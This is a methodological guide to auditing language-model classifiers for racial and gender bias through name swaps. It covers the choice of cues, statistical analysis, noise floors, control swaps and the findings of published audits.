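Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, object to using names as stand-ins for demographic categories, even if the names are better matched. What a name conveys depends on place and time. Italian parents tend to give the name Andrea to boys and German parents to girls, and Germans associate Kevin with a lower social class. The categories also combine several things. "Gender" can mean how people identify, how they grew up, how they present themselves or how others see them, and a name may match some of these and not others. Researchers who drop every ambiguous name end up studying an unrepresentative set of people.

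Gautam and colleagues therefore want researchers to decide first whether they are studying names or people. They accept studies of what a model associates with a name. They call it "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about gender bias from invented people with gendered names, because this reinforces crude ideas about names and identity. They reject conclusions about real people's identities based only on names. They also want researchers to consider the cultural setting, who could be harmed, and whether the work is still worth doing.

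A name-swap test uses invented applicants, so it falls into the category that Gautam and colleagues consider barely acceptable. Their criticism bears more on how an auditor should describe the result than on whether to run the test. The evidence can show that the classifier preferred names most Americans read as White, but not that it preferred White applicants. The narrower finding can still be serious, because a classifier that marks people down for being called Lakisha harms real people with that name, however they identify.

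### Names compared with other cues

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether auditors would reach the same conclusion if they signalled race in some other way. They wrote 14,440 questions in which a user asks whether to seek medical care, what salary to request or whether some treatment is illegal. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. They put the questions to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B. The models could reply only with yes, no or a dollar figure.

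Tonneau and colleagues signalled race in four ways. In two of them, a note in the model's memory either gave the user's first name or stated outright that the user was, for example, a Black male. In the third, they translated the question into African American English. In the fourth, they placed an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real Black or White American before the question. They used 50 names per race and gender from each of three lists, 50 sets of conversations from each of two sources and 23 explicit descriptions, for a total of 14.8 million prompts.

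For every question, they calculated how far each cue moved a model's average answer from its answer without any cue. They then correlated these shifts between cues for the same group. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues had the same pattern of effects across questions. The three name lists correlated with one another at about 0.99, although they had few names in common. The two sources of conversations correlated at 0.92, and names correlated with explicit statements at 0.84. Dialect's correlation with the other cues averaged only 0.49.

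Black names and White names also correlated with each other at about 0.99, so most of the agreement between name lists may be the effect of adding any name at all. Across all the cues, answers for Black and White users under the same cue were much more alike (0.98) than answers for users of the same race under different cues (0.66).

The choice of cue could also reverse the apparent direction of bias. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users in each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, at least one cue gave a ratio clearly above 1 and another clearly below 1. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, the ratios ranged from 0.96 to 1.02. Eight of the nine combinations also had such a reversal for gender.

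A single cue led to a different conclusion from the majority of cues in 32 percent of comparisons for race and 23 percent for gender. Dialect disagreed with the majority most often, and names rarely did. This does not show that names are the most accurate cue, because the majority may be wrong and the three name lists counted as three of at most eight votes. The gaps were also small, with every ratio for race between 0.92 and 1.08. Samples this large can establish the direction of a difference even when few auditors would act on it.

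This is partly because the models often did not connect the cue with the intended race. Tonneau and colleagues showed each model the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, White or unknown. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue that each model labelled as Black. Ranges cover the different lists or sources.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
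| Explicit statement | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0 | 9.7 |
| First name | 4.7 to 11.2 | 0 | 8.6 to 35.6 |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1 to 1.7 | 0 | 0.2 |

Gaddis's respondents recognised Black first names far more often than any of these models did. The comparison is rough because the names and questions differed and because a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect how it processes a name elsewhere. Even so, if a name-swap test shows no bias, the model may not have detected race from the names, and a stronger cue might produce a different result.

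The cues also changed other features of the text. Questions averaged 42 words without a cue and up to 288 with an earlier conversation before them. The dialect version had simpler grammar and was compared only with the same question in standard English, so any difference could reflect informality as well as race. OLMo2 never labelled a dialect prompt as Black, yet dialect produced larger gaps in it than in the other two models. It was evidently responding to the wording itself, which would still disadvantage people who write this way.

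Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, ran a similar comparison with seven models and six cues, none of them dialect. They report that the cues were highly correlated overall, but they correlated the answers themselves, not the shifts from an uncued answer. Those correlations can be high even when the cues shift answers differently, because a question that gets a yes under one cue will usually get a yes under another. They too found that the choice of cue can change conclusions about differences between groups, and that very explicit cues produced stronger bias than subtler ones.

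### Choosing the cues

An auditor needs several names per group, and the analysis must allow for differences between them. Published ratings are a better starting point than intuition. *Validated Names Selection* is an online tool for searching 600 names that Crabtree, Kim and colleagues had people rate for race, income, education and citizenship. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* covers far more names, including 136,000 first names from voter records in six Southern states, but it shows who has a name, not how others perceive it. American data are of little use for an audit in another country. For Germany, *Perceived Biological and Social Characteristics of a Representative Set of German First Names* has ratings of 2,000 names for sex, foreign origin and familiarity. Whatever the source, the auditor should also check what the model infers from the chosen names, as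 Tonneau and colleagues did.

Matching names more closely on class may weaken the racial signal, because the Black names that suggest an educated family are the ones that Gaddis's respondents most often failed to read as Black. Researchers who count beliefs about class as part of perceiving race, an option that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raised, would not match names on class at all. Crabtree and colleagues consider either approach defensible if researchers say which effect they want to measure and choose names accordingly. An auditor with enough queries can use both matched and unmatched names and report the gap for each set separately.

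Names should also match on frequency and, where the auditor can check how the model splits them, on token count. An auditor who can't check this can add a set of rare White names. If the classifier treats those names like the Black names, rarity is a plausible explanation for the gap. Also running every application without a name would reveal a general penalty like Qwen's.

Finally, the audit should include at least one other kind of cue that is likely to appear in use. Résumés contain names, colleges and applicants' own writing, but seldom a statement of race. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue, along with the range, because a pooled average could hide gaps in opposite directions. Each result supports a claim about that cue only. If a screener gives Lakisha and Emily the same score, the auditor still has to test how it scores a Black applicant called Ashley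 who lists a historically Black college.

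## How to run and analyse a name-swap test

Once an auditor has chosen names, running the test is mostly a matter of submitting the same inputs under each name. Interpreting the results is harder, because a language model may change its decision even when the input stays the same, and a thousand comparisons built from a few résumés provide much less evidence than they appear to.

### Choosing the decision and the inputs

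The auditor first writes down which decision to test and the smallest difference that would matter. For a résumé screener, this might be a gap of 2 percentage points between the shortlisting rates for two names. Choosing the figure means judging the consequences of a gap, and fixing it in advance stops the auditor from picking one that suits the results. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews treated differences of less than 1 point on a 0–10 pain scale as negligible, because earlier research had put the smallest clinically important change at about 2 points. That research measured change within patients who had chronic pain. Young and Matthews concede that their margin is therefore generous for comparing one patient with another, so they also reported results for narrower margins.

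Test inputs should resemble those the classifier receives in use. Gao and colleagues used 6,007 real entry-level job postings, sampled to match the mix of firms in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, and gave their invented candidates schools and past employers that suited each posting's area and industry. The sample should also include borderline cases, where changing the name is most likely to change the decision.

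A test can also miss an effect if the input contains the answer. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating in the case description. Two of the four models always copied that number and the other two usually did, so the patient's race or sex had almost no chance to affect the score. For the main study, they replaced the rating with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room.

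The number of names matters as well as their quality. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a résumé audit with 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Within each racial group, men and women had the same surname, so surnames could not cause a difference between them.

### Crossing names with inputs

Every input should appear under every name, because otherwise one group's names may end up on weaker applications. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, followed this rule in their main experiment, which put 12 applications under 40 names each in hiring, lending and medical triage. But in a smaller follow-up on the wording of the instructions, each application appeared under only some of the names. The applications that received Black names had a baseline rating of 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for those that received White names. Under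 one wording, this made the models appear to mark Black names down by 0.32 points. The difference shrank to 0.01 when Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications.

The instructions, model version and settings should stay the same throughout, and each query should start a new conversation. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a lapse in a pilot audit of language models that make a series of decisions about invented patients. A model declined to answer one prompt about prescribing, so the researchers reissued it with an explanation that the patients were not real. They did this only for the reference group, which made two of the six decisions impossible to compare.

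A company can update a hosted model without notice, so an auditor who runs every White name on Monday and every Black name on Tuesday could mistake the effect of an update for discrimination. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing queries from different conditions in random order and recording the time of each query.

### Flip rates, gaps and scores

Let aᵢ be 1 if the classifier shortlists input i under name A and 0 if it rejects it, and let bᵢ be the same for name B. Over n inputs,

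flip rate = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

gap in selection rates = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

The flip rate counts every changed decision. Changes in opposite directions cancel in the gap, so a classifier can have a flip rate of 10 percent and a gap of zero.

If the classifier also gives scores, the auditor can calculate the mean score difference, which shows the direction of the change, and the mean absolute score difference, which measures only its size. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in several fields, uses both the flip rate and the mean absolute score difference. An earlier study of agents that check the quality of call-centre work found that neither measure made the other redundant. A change in score flips a decision only if the score crosses the threshold.

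Some older measures compare many names at once. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, took 1,000 real comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. They then ran the comments through one classifier that scored toxicity from 0 to 1 and another that scored sentiment from −1 to 1. They defined four measures:

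| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| ScoreSens | For one name, the average change in score when it replaces the original word |
| ScoreDev | The standard deviation of a comment's scores across names, averaged over comments |
| ScoreRange | A comment's highest score minus its lowest across names, averaged over comments |
| LabelDist | Of the comments labelled toxic with the original word, the name or both, the share labelled toxic in only one version, averaged over names |

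ScoreRange was 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment, depending on the source of the comments. Some names raised toxicity scores by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered them by almost 0.02. LabelDist ranged from about 0.10 to 0.40 as the threshold for calling a comment toxic varied. These classifiers are now old, but the measures remain useful for finding names that a classifier scores unusually. They are less suited to comparing groups, because only ScoreSens shows whether a name raises or lowers the score. ScoreRange also tends to grow as an auditor adds names, so its values cannot be compared between audits that used different numbers of names.

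### A worked example

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 different résumés to a screener, each once under name A and once under name B. The screener shortlists 60 of them only under name A and 40 only under name B. The other 900 get the same result under both names. The flip rate is 100/1,000, or 10 percent, and the gap is (60 − 40)/1,000, or 2 percentage points in favour of A.

To calculate a confidence interval for the gap, the auditor records the difference for each résumé as +1, −1 or 0. The variance of these differences is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996, so the standard error of their average is √(0.0996/1,000), or 1.0 point. The 95 percent interval is therefore 2 ± 1.96 points, or about 0 to 4 points.

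McNemar's test looks only at the 100 résumés whose decision changed. If the names made no difference, each change would be equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

which gives a p-value of about 0.046. A common correction for small counts subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which lowers the statistic to 3.61 and raises the p-value to about 0.057. An exact calculation with coin tosses also gives 0.057. The result thus falls on either side of the conventional 0.05 line depending on a technicality, and an auditor should describe it as weak evidence in either case. By contrast, the 953 and 443 changed decisions that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo give a statistic of about 186, although pairs that share a job posting or a name are not fully independent.

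Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. If the screener shortlisted 440 résumés under both names, its selection rates would be 50 percent for A and 48 percent for B. If an auditor found the same rates by testing each name on a separate set of 1,000 résumés, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points instead of 1.0, and the interval would run from about −2 to 6 points.

How much the same gap matters also depends on the selection rates. If the screener shortlisted no application under both names, the rates would be 6 and 4 percent, and applicants with name B would be two thirds as likely to be shortlisted as applicants with name A. With rates of 50 and 48 percent, they would be 96 percent as likely. The auditor therefore needs to report both rates as well as the gap.

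### The noise floor

The calculation so far does not show how many of the 100 changes were caused by the names. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so its decision may change when the auditor resubmits an identical input. The noise floor is the share of decisions that change this way.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this floor, the rate at which decisions change between identical runs, by running sixteen invented patients through the same model ten times. The model, which its interface identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, made six yes-or-no decisions about each patient. Decisions differed in 8.7 percent of comparisons between two runs. The rate was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so some of that disagreement may reflect an unclear question.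 Five other models had overall floors between 2.5 and 23.7 percent, and size, developer and hosting did not explain their order. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor for each system and decision.

The floor is exactly the flip rate to expect if names have no effect. Suppose the model shortlists a given résumé with probability p under name A and q under name B. The chance that one run under each name gives different decisions is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs under name A differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two under name B with probability 2q(1 − q). A little algebra gives

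expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p − q)²

A flip rate detects small effects poorly because the effect is squared. If a name raises the chance of being shortlisted from 50 to 60 percent, the expected flip rate rises only from 49 to 50 percent. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that a flip rate no higher than the floor is not evidence of fairness. They also advise measuring the floor under both names, because the flip rate can fall below a floor measured under only one, even when the name has an effect.

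Suppose that rerunning identical inputs in the worked example flips 8 percent of decisions under either name. Most of the 10 percent flip rate is then noise. The remaining 2 percent could mean that the name entirely decides the outcome for one résumé in fifty, or that it shifts every résumé's chances by 14 points, slightly more often in A's favour than in B's. It could also be chance. If the 8 percent rate also came from 1,000 comparisons, the confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly −0.5 to 4.5 points. The evidence of bias is the 60 to 40 split in favour of A, since noise alone should produce about as many changes in favour of A as of B.

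If the floor were zero, the name swap would have caused all 100 changes, even if they split 50 to 50. McNemar's test would then only check whether the tilt towards A would persist in other résumés.

Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero does not always remove the noise. It removed all the noise in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. A model on a company's servers still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3 percent of comparisons, probably because of small rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is handling.

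An audit at temperature zero tests a different system if the deployed one runs at a higher temperature. A model that shortlists a candidate 51 percent of the time under one name and 49 percent under another would, at temperature zero, always shortlist the first and never the second. If the rates were 90 and 70 percent, it would always shortlist the candidate under both names, and the audit would find no difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

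Repeating each query and averaging the results is safer, but this reduces only the noise in each résumé's result, not the variation between résumés. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Running each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and even unlimited runs would reduce it by only two thirds. An auditor will often get a more precise average gap by using extra queries on new résumés.

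Some systems accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, and using the same seed under both names can remove much of the noise. But the auditor must not compare a same-seed flip rate with a floor measured on different seeds. In one of Young and Matthews's tests, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its opioid recommendation in 17.9 percent of reruns with a new seed. Changing the patient's stated race or sex changed the recommendation in 5.7 percent of pairs with the same seed and 19.3 percent with different seeds. Only the 19.3 percent is comparable with the 17.9 percent floor, because both were measured on different seeds.

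### Pairs that share a résumé or a name

In the worked example, each of the 1,000 pairs came from a different résumé. An auditor could also get 1,000 pairs from 20 résumés by submitting each one under 50 pairs of names. The flip rate and gap might be identical, but a classifier tends to treat pairs built on the same résumé alike, so they provide less evidence than pairs built on different résumés.

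Suppose all the changes come from four borderline résumés:

| Résumé | Shortlisted only under the A name | Shortlisted only under the B name | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | +30 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | +15 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Other 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are still 60 and 40, but two résumés favour the A names, two favour the B names, and the overall gap depends on which borderline résumés the auditor happened to include. Treating each résumé's average difference as a single observation raises the standard error from 1.0 to 4.0 points. The 95 percent interval then runs from about −6 to 10 points.

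A sign-flip test shows the same weakness. If names make no difference, each résumé's net result is as likely to be positive as negative. The four non-zero results can take 16 combinations of signs, and 12 of these give a gap of at least 2 points in either direction. The p-value is therefore 12/16, or 0.75, instead of 0.046.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this kind of grouping. Writing d for a pair's difference and d̄ for the average difference, the formula adds up the deviations within each résumé before squaring them:

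standard error = (1/n) √[ Σ over résumés ( Σ over pairs (d − d̄) )² ]

Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Instead of calculating a clustered standard error, an auditor can draw whole résumés at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measure how much the gap varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies this method to paraphrases of the same question. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

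An auditor who uses one name per group can't distinguish the effect of the group from the effect of the particular name. Young and Matthews used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Gemma 3 rated the pain of the other seven combinations of race and sex 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If they had used only Greg Baker, they might have concluded that the model rated White men's pain lower than that of other groups. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it may be due to chance.

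To check whether a racial gap reflects more than differences between individual names, an auditor with five names per group can divide the ten names into two sets of five in all 252 possible ways and recalculate the gap each time. If many of these divisions produce a gap as large as the racial one, differences between individual names are enough to explain it. An auditor can also use a mixed-effects regression, which gives each name and each résumé its own random offset, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. They also repeated their analysis leaving out one name or one application at a time, to see whether any single one accounted for the results.

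### Testing many groups

An auditor who compares seven groups with a reference group has seven chances of a false alarm. Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent or less. The auditor sorts the seven p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The worked example's 0.046 would fail because the smallest of seven must be below about 0.007. In Young and Matthews's study, the correction raised one p-value from 0.015 to 0.103.

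The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the expected share of reported differences that are false alarms, which suits a broad search whose findings will be investigated further. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either method to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. An auditor with one main question can avoid much of the loss of statistical power by naming that question in advance, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, and treating everything else as secondary.

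Using few inputs and many comparisons can make it impossible to get a statistically significant result. With six patient cases, a sign-flip test has 64 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. Young and Matthews could not have obtained a result from their six cases that stayed significant after correction for seven comparisons, however biased the model was, so they relied mainly on a second set of 50 cases.

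### What a null result can rule out

A statistically insignificant result may mean that there is no bias or that the test was too small to detect one. The minimum detectable effect helps to distinguish these. It is the smallest true gap that a test would detect with a given probability, usually 80 percent, for which it is about 2.8 times the standard error. In the worked example, it is 2.8 points with 1,000 résumés and about 11 points with the 20 résumés. Even the larger test would miss a true gap of 2 points about half the time. Detecting that gap with 80 percent probability would take nearly 2,000 résumés, and detecting a gap of 1 point would take nearly 8,000.

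Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a change of identity that raised the probability of a decision by about 10 percentage points for every patient. With one run per identity, McNemar's test detected the effect 15 percent of the time with 50 patients, 44 percent with 100 and 94 percent with 300. When they made the change raise the probability for half the patients and lower it for the rest, the test detected it only 5 percent of the time, even with 300 patients. To find effects that cancel in this way, an auditor needs repeated runs of each résumé under each name, or separate results for types of résumé chosen in advance.

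An equivalence test can support the claim that a gap is small. The auditor fixes a margin in advance and declares the gap equivalent to zero only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval falls inside it. This amounts to two tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5 percent error rate. In the worked example with 1,000 résumés, the interval is 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the screener would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 3. With 20 résumés, the interval is about −5 to 9 points, and the screener fails at both margins, although an ordinary test found no significant gap.

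A gap can therefore be statistically different from zero and still count as negligible, so the conclusion depends on whether the margin is defensible. Young and Matthews took their margin from clinical research. Vohra and Ravikiran set theirs at the size of the disparities reported in an earlier study. This is a good way to test whether that study's findings extend to other settings, but it does not show that smaller disparities are harmless.

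An auditor can plant artificial disparities in the results to check whether the analysis detects them. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings. When they planted a disparity of 0.50 rank positions, they recovered 0.48, and when they planted 0.25, they recovered 0.19. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, their estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. This tests the statistics but not whether the model detected the names. To test that, an auditor could instruct a copy of the system to favour one group and see whether it can do so from the names alone.

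### Control swaps

Changing a name alters its spelling, length and rarity as well as the group it suggests. Control swaps measure how much the classifier responds to changes that should be unrelated to race or sex.

The most useful control is to swap two names from the same group. If replacing Emily with Anne changes nearly as many decisions as replacing Emily with Lakisha, most of the changes are not due to race. The auditor can also divide same-group names into two arbitrary sets and look for a gap in decisions between them. Vohra and Ravikiran did this to estimate how often their design would produce false alarms.

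Adding an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, shows how the classifier responds to any small edit. Adding a nonsense word shows how it responds to an unfamiliar string of letters. In their pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues used an eye colour as the irrelevant detail and an invented nationality as the nonsense word, and reran an unchanged prompt to measure noise. They regard a disparity as credible only if it exceeds the largest difference produced by these three controls. The pilot had only 24 decisions per comparison. Switching the patient from a White man with private insurance to a Black woman on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, changed six of them. Rerunning the unchanged prompt changed five, so the six changes are weak evidence of a disparity.

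Controls can also change more than one thing. Swapping in a nonsense word removes a recognisable name as well as adding an unfamiliar one, and changing a hobby may suggest a different social class. A large response to a control also doesn't prove that the response to a name associated with a racial group is unrelated to race, since a classifier can react to both rarity and race.

### A search model that responded to names

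*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) shows how controls can change the interpretation of an audit. Kong studied ColBERTv2, a search model that could rank professional profiles against a recruiter's query. The model finds the best match in a profile for each word of the query and adds up the match scores, so Kong could break down any change in a profile's total score by query word.

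Kong paired queries such as "Who is an experienced doctor?", covering 33 professions, with 14 short profiles. Swapping the name in each profile, using 120 pairs made from 60 first names, gave 55,440 tests. Changing the name clearly affected the scores. In one test, replacing Neha with Jasmine raised a profile's score from 2.47 to 2.72. The query's grammatical words, such as "who" and "is", responded 1.44 times as strongly as "experienced" and the name of the profession. This pattern appeared in all 33 professions, and Kong had interpreted it as an effect of identity in an earlier draft of the study.

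Kong then made other types of changes to the profiles, using five word pairs for each. The middle column gives the average change in score as a percentage of the score. The last column compares the response of grammatical words with that of the other query words.

| Change to the profile | Change in score (%) | Grammatical words vs others |
|---|---|---|
| White name to Black name | 11.4 | 1.39 |
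| Emily to an invented word, such as Zephyrox | 13.7 | 1.59 |
| "Ten" to another number | 1.5 | 1.40 or 1.61 |
| One university or company to another | 4.7 | 0.92 |
| One adjective to another | 3.4 | 1.17 |

The pattern that had seemed to reflect identity was at least as strong for numbers and invented words. An invented word moved scores slightly more than a Black name did. With only five pairs per change, the estimates are too imprecise to show that names and these controls have equal effects, but they provide no evidence that the pattern is specific to names.

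The main set of tests also included same-group swaps. Swaps between races changed scores only 1.09 times as much as swaps within a race, a difference that was not statistically clear. Swaps between genders changed scores 1.21 times as much as swaps within a gender, which was clearer. So the model was highly sensitive to names, but most of that sensitivity remained when race or gender stayed the same.

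Kong also tried to use the other 59 names to predict each name's effect on the grammatical words. Race and gender labels explained about 11 percent of the variation, and short letter sequences explained 13 percent. Because spelling and social group are correlated, neither figure isolates a cause. Kong does not conclude that the model is unbiased, and the results come from one model run in a non-standard way on mostly artificial profiles.

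The earlier draft was wrong partly because of a faulty control. The program that replaced "ten" with another number also changed it inside other words, turning "extensive" into "exfifteensive" in 80 of 120 tests. Kong first withdrew that control, then repaired it and found that it undermined the original interpretation. A second error, an omitted step in the model's calculations, had exaggerated the contrast between names and some of the controls. Correcting it changed the main result only from 1.43 to 1.44, so repeating the main test would not have exposed the problem.

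### Ratings, yes-or-no answers and rankings

An auditor can ask a language model to rate each application, accept or reject it, or rank several together. Vohra and Ravikiran used all three formats on the same material, with ratings from 1 to 5 and rankings of four applications.

Ratings can reveal a shift too small to change a decision, but they may be coarser than they look. The four models in Young and Matthews's first study used only two to four different values on the 0–10 pain scale, and one gave each case the same rating regardless of the patient's identity. A rating gap also has no definite consequence until someone chooses a cut-off.

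Yes-or-no answers correspond directly to what happens to an applicant, and they let the auditor calculate selection rates and flip rates. But they reveal little if the classifier accepts or rejects nearly everyone, because changing the name will then rarely change the answer.

Rankings show what happens when applicants compete for limited places, where even a slight preference could decide who comes first. But in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the application listed first gained 0.11 of a position on average, so an auditor has to list every group in every position equally often. The models always ranked the four applications as tied when only the names differed. They also did so when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show anything specific to race. Forbidding ties would have forced the models to choose an arbitrary order, probably based on where each application was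 listed.

Vohra and Ravikiran ranked applications of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at each quality level and in each position. This made the purpose of the test less obvious but reduced its precision. With 150 groups of four hiring applications, the smallest difference they could detect was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for ratings. They needed 750 groups to detect a difference of 0.07.

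Rankings are also unstable for reasons unrelated to favouring a group. Kong gave every candidate in a pool the same name, then changed it to another name for all of them. The top candidate changed in 17 percent of trials with pools of ten and in 45.5 percent with pools of 50.

The best format is the one the deployed system uses, because a result in one format may not hold in another. If the auditor doesn't know which format the system uses, testing more than one is worthwhile.

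### Reporting the result

For the worked example, the auditor would report selection rates of 50 and 48 percent, a gap of 2.0 points with an interval of 0 to 4, and a flip rate of 10 percent beside the noise floor of 8 percent. The auditor would also explain that the 1,000 pairs came from 1,000 different résumés but used only two names, so the gap might reflect something peculiar to either name. The report would list every comparison the auditor made, the margin chosen in advance and the results of the control swaps. A system that makes several kinds of decision needs separate figures for each.

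The report should identify the exact system, including the model version, temperature, instructions and date. Young and Matthews ran the same Gemma 3 model in compressed form on their own computer and at higher numerical precision through a commercial service. The commercial version recommended the higher opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often, so an audit of one version would have been a poor guide to the other.

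## What name-swap audits of language models have found

Name-swap audits of language models have reached different results about which groups the models favour and by how much. Some found a preference for White men, others found a preference for women and Black applicants, and two large audits from late 2026 found almost no reliable differences. The auditors used different models, questions and test materials, any of which could explain the different results.

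### The audits of 2023 and 2024

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about an invented person, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole or make a job offer, with yes always the better outcome for that person. They then varied the person's age, race and gender and recorded the probability of a yes. When the question stated race and gender outright, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-White people over White men, and it disfavoured people over 60. When only a name signalled race and gender, the racial advantages were much smaller, and the one for Black names was not statistically significant. Adding a sentence to the prompt, such as a statement that discrimination is illegal,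 removed most of the differences.

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, found that GPT-4's advice about a named person disadvantaged Black people and women in most scenarios, with the worst results for names associated with Black women. They asked questions such as what to offer for the person's bicycle, what starting salary to propose or how likely the person was to win a chess match. They ran 42 prompts with each of 40 names 100 times, collecting 168,000 answers. GPT-4 suggested much lower opening offers, for instance, when the seller of a bicycle or car had a name associated with Black people. The one consistent exception was basketball, where it favoured Black athletes. Five other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, gave similar results. In most scenarios, the gaps nearly vanished when the prompt included a relevant number, such as the bicycle's $500 guide price.

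The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes a study in which Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which rank résumés by how closely the text matches a query. HR Dive reports that across 550 real résumés, the models favoured White names 85 percent of the time and women's names 11 percent of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. These percentages measure how often the models showed a preference, not how strong it was.

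Other audits had mixed results. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) reported that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) used about 361,000 résumés. The models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with the same qualifications, according to VoxDev's summary in *AI in hiring*. An auditor who compared Black and White names without separating men from women could have missed the disadvantage to Black men.

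Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But the models' age does not explain why the audits disagreed. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none. Salinas and colleagues suggest that the second audit missed the bias because yes-or-no answers are too coarse. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues later found a gap in GPT-3.5-turbo using yes-or-no answers and 24,024 pairs.

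### Older and newer models

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of Gao and colleagues' 14 models released before 2024, and the only one that favoured White names. Of the other 13, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, although two of these results would not remain significant after correction for testing 14 models. The other four showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve newer models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

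Gao and colleagues think that post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's responses, first overcorrected the bias in older models and then moved towards neutrality. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and they also suspected post-training was the cause. Neither team tested this explanation directly. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) compared successive versions of several models and found less racial and gender bias in recent ones, but bias related to education persisted.

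The table gives Gao and colleagues' results for two developers. Positive numbers favour White names.

| Model | Released | Racial gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Meta Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |

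OpenAI's models fit the proposed pattern. Meta's two models might too, but the newer one is also almost nine times as large, so size could explain the difference. Anthropic's models moved the other way, from no clear racial gap in Claude 3 Haiku to a 0.7-point gap favouring Black names in the later Claude Haiku 4.5.

The evidence that older models favoured White people is also thin, since this audit included only one that did. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured non-White people. GPT-4o, released in 2024, still disadvantaged Black names in the prompts that Salinas and colleagues used. A model's release date therefore explains at most some of the disagreement.

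### What the auditor asks for

The same model can favour different groups in different tasks. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites an audit by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women's names when choosing among job candidates, but gave women lower salaries when setting pay for one candidate at a time.

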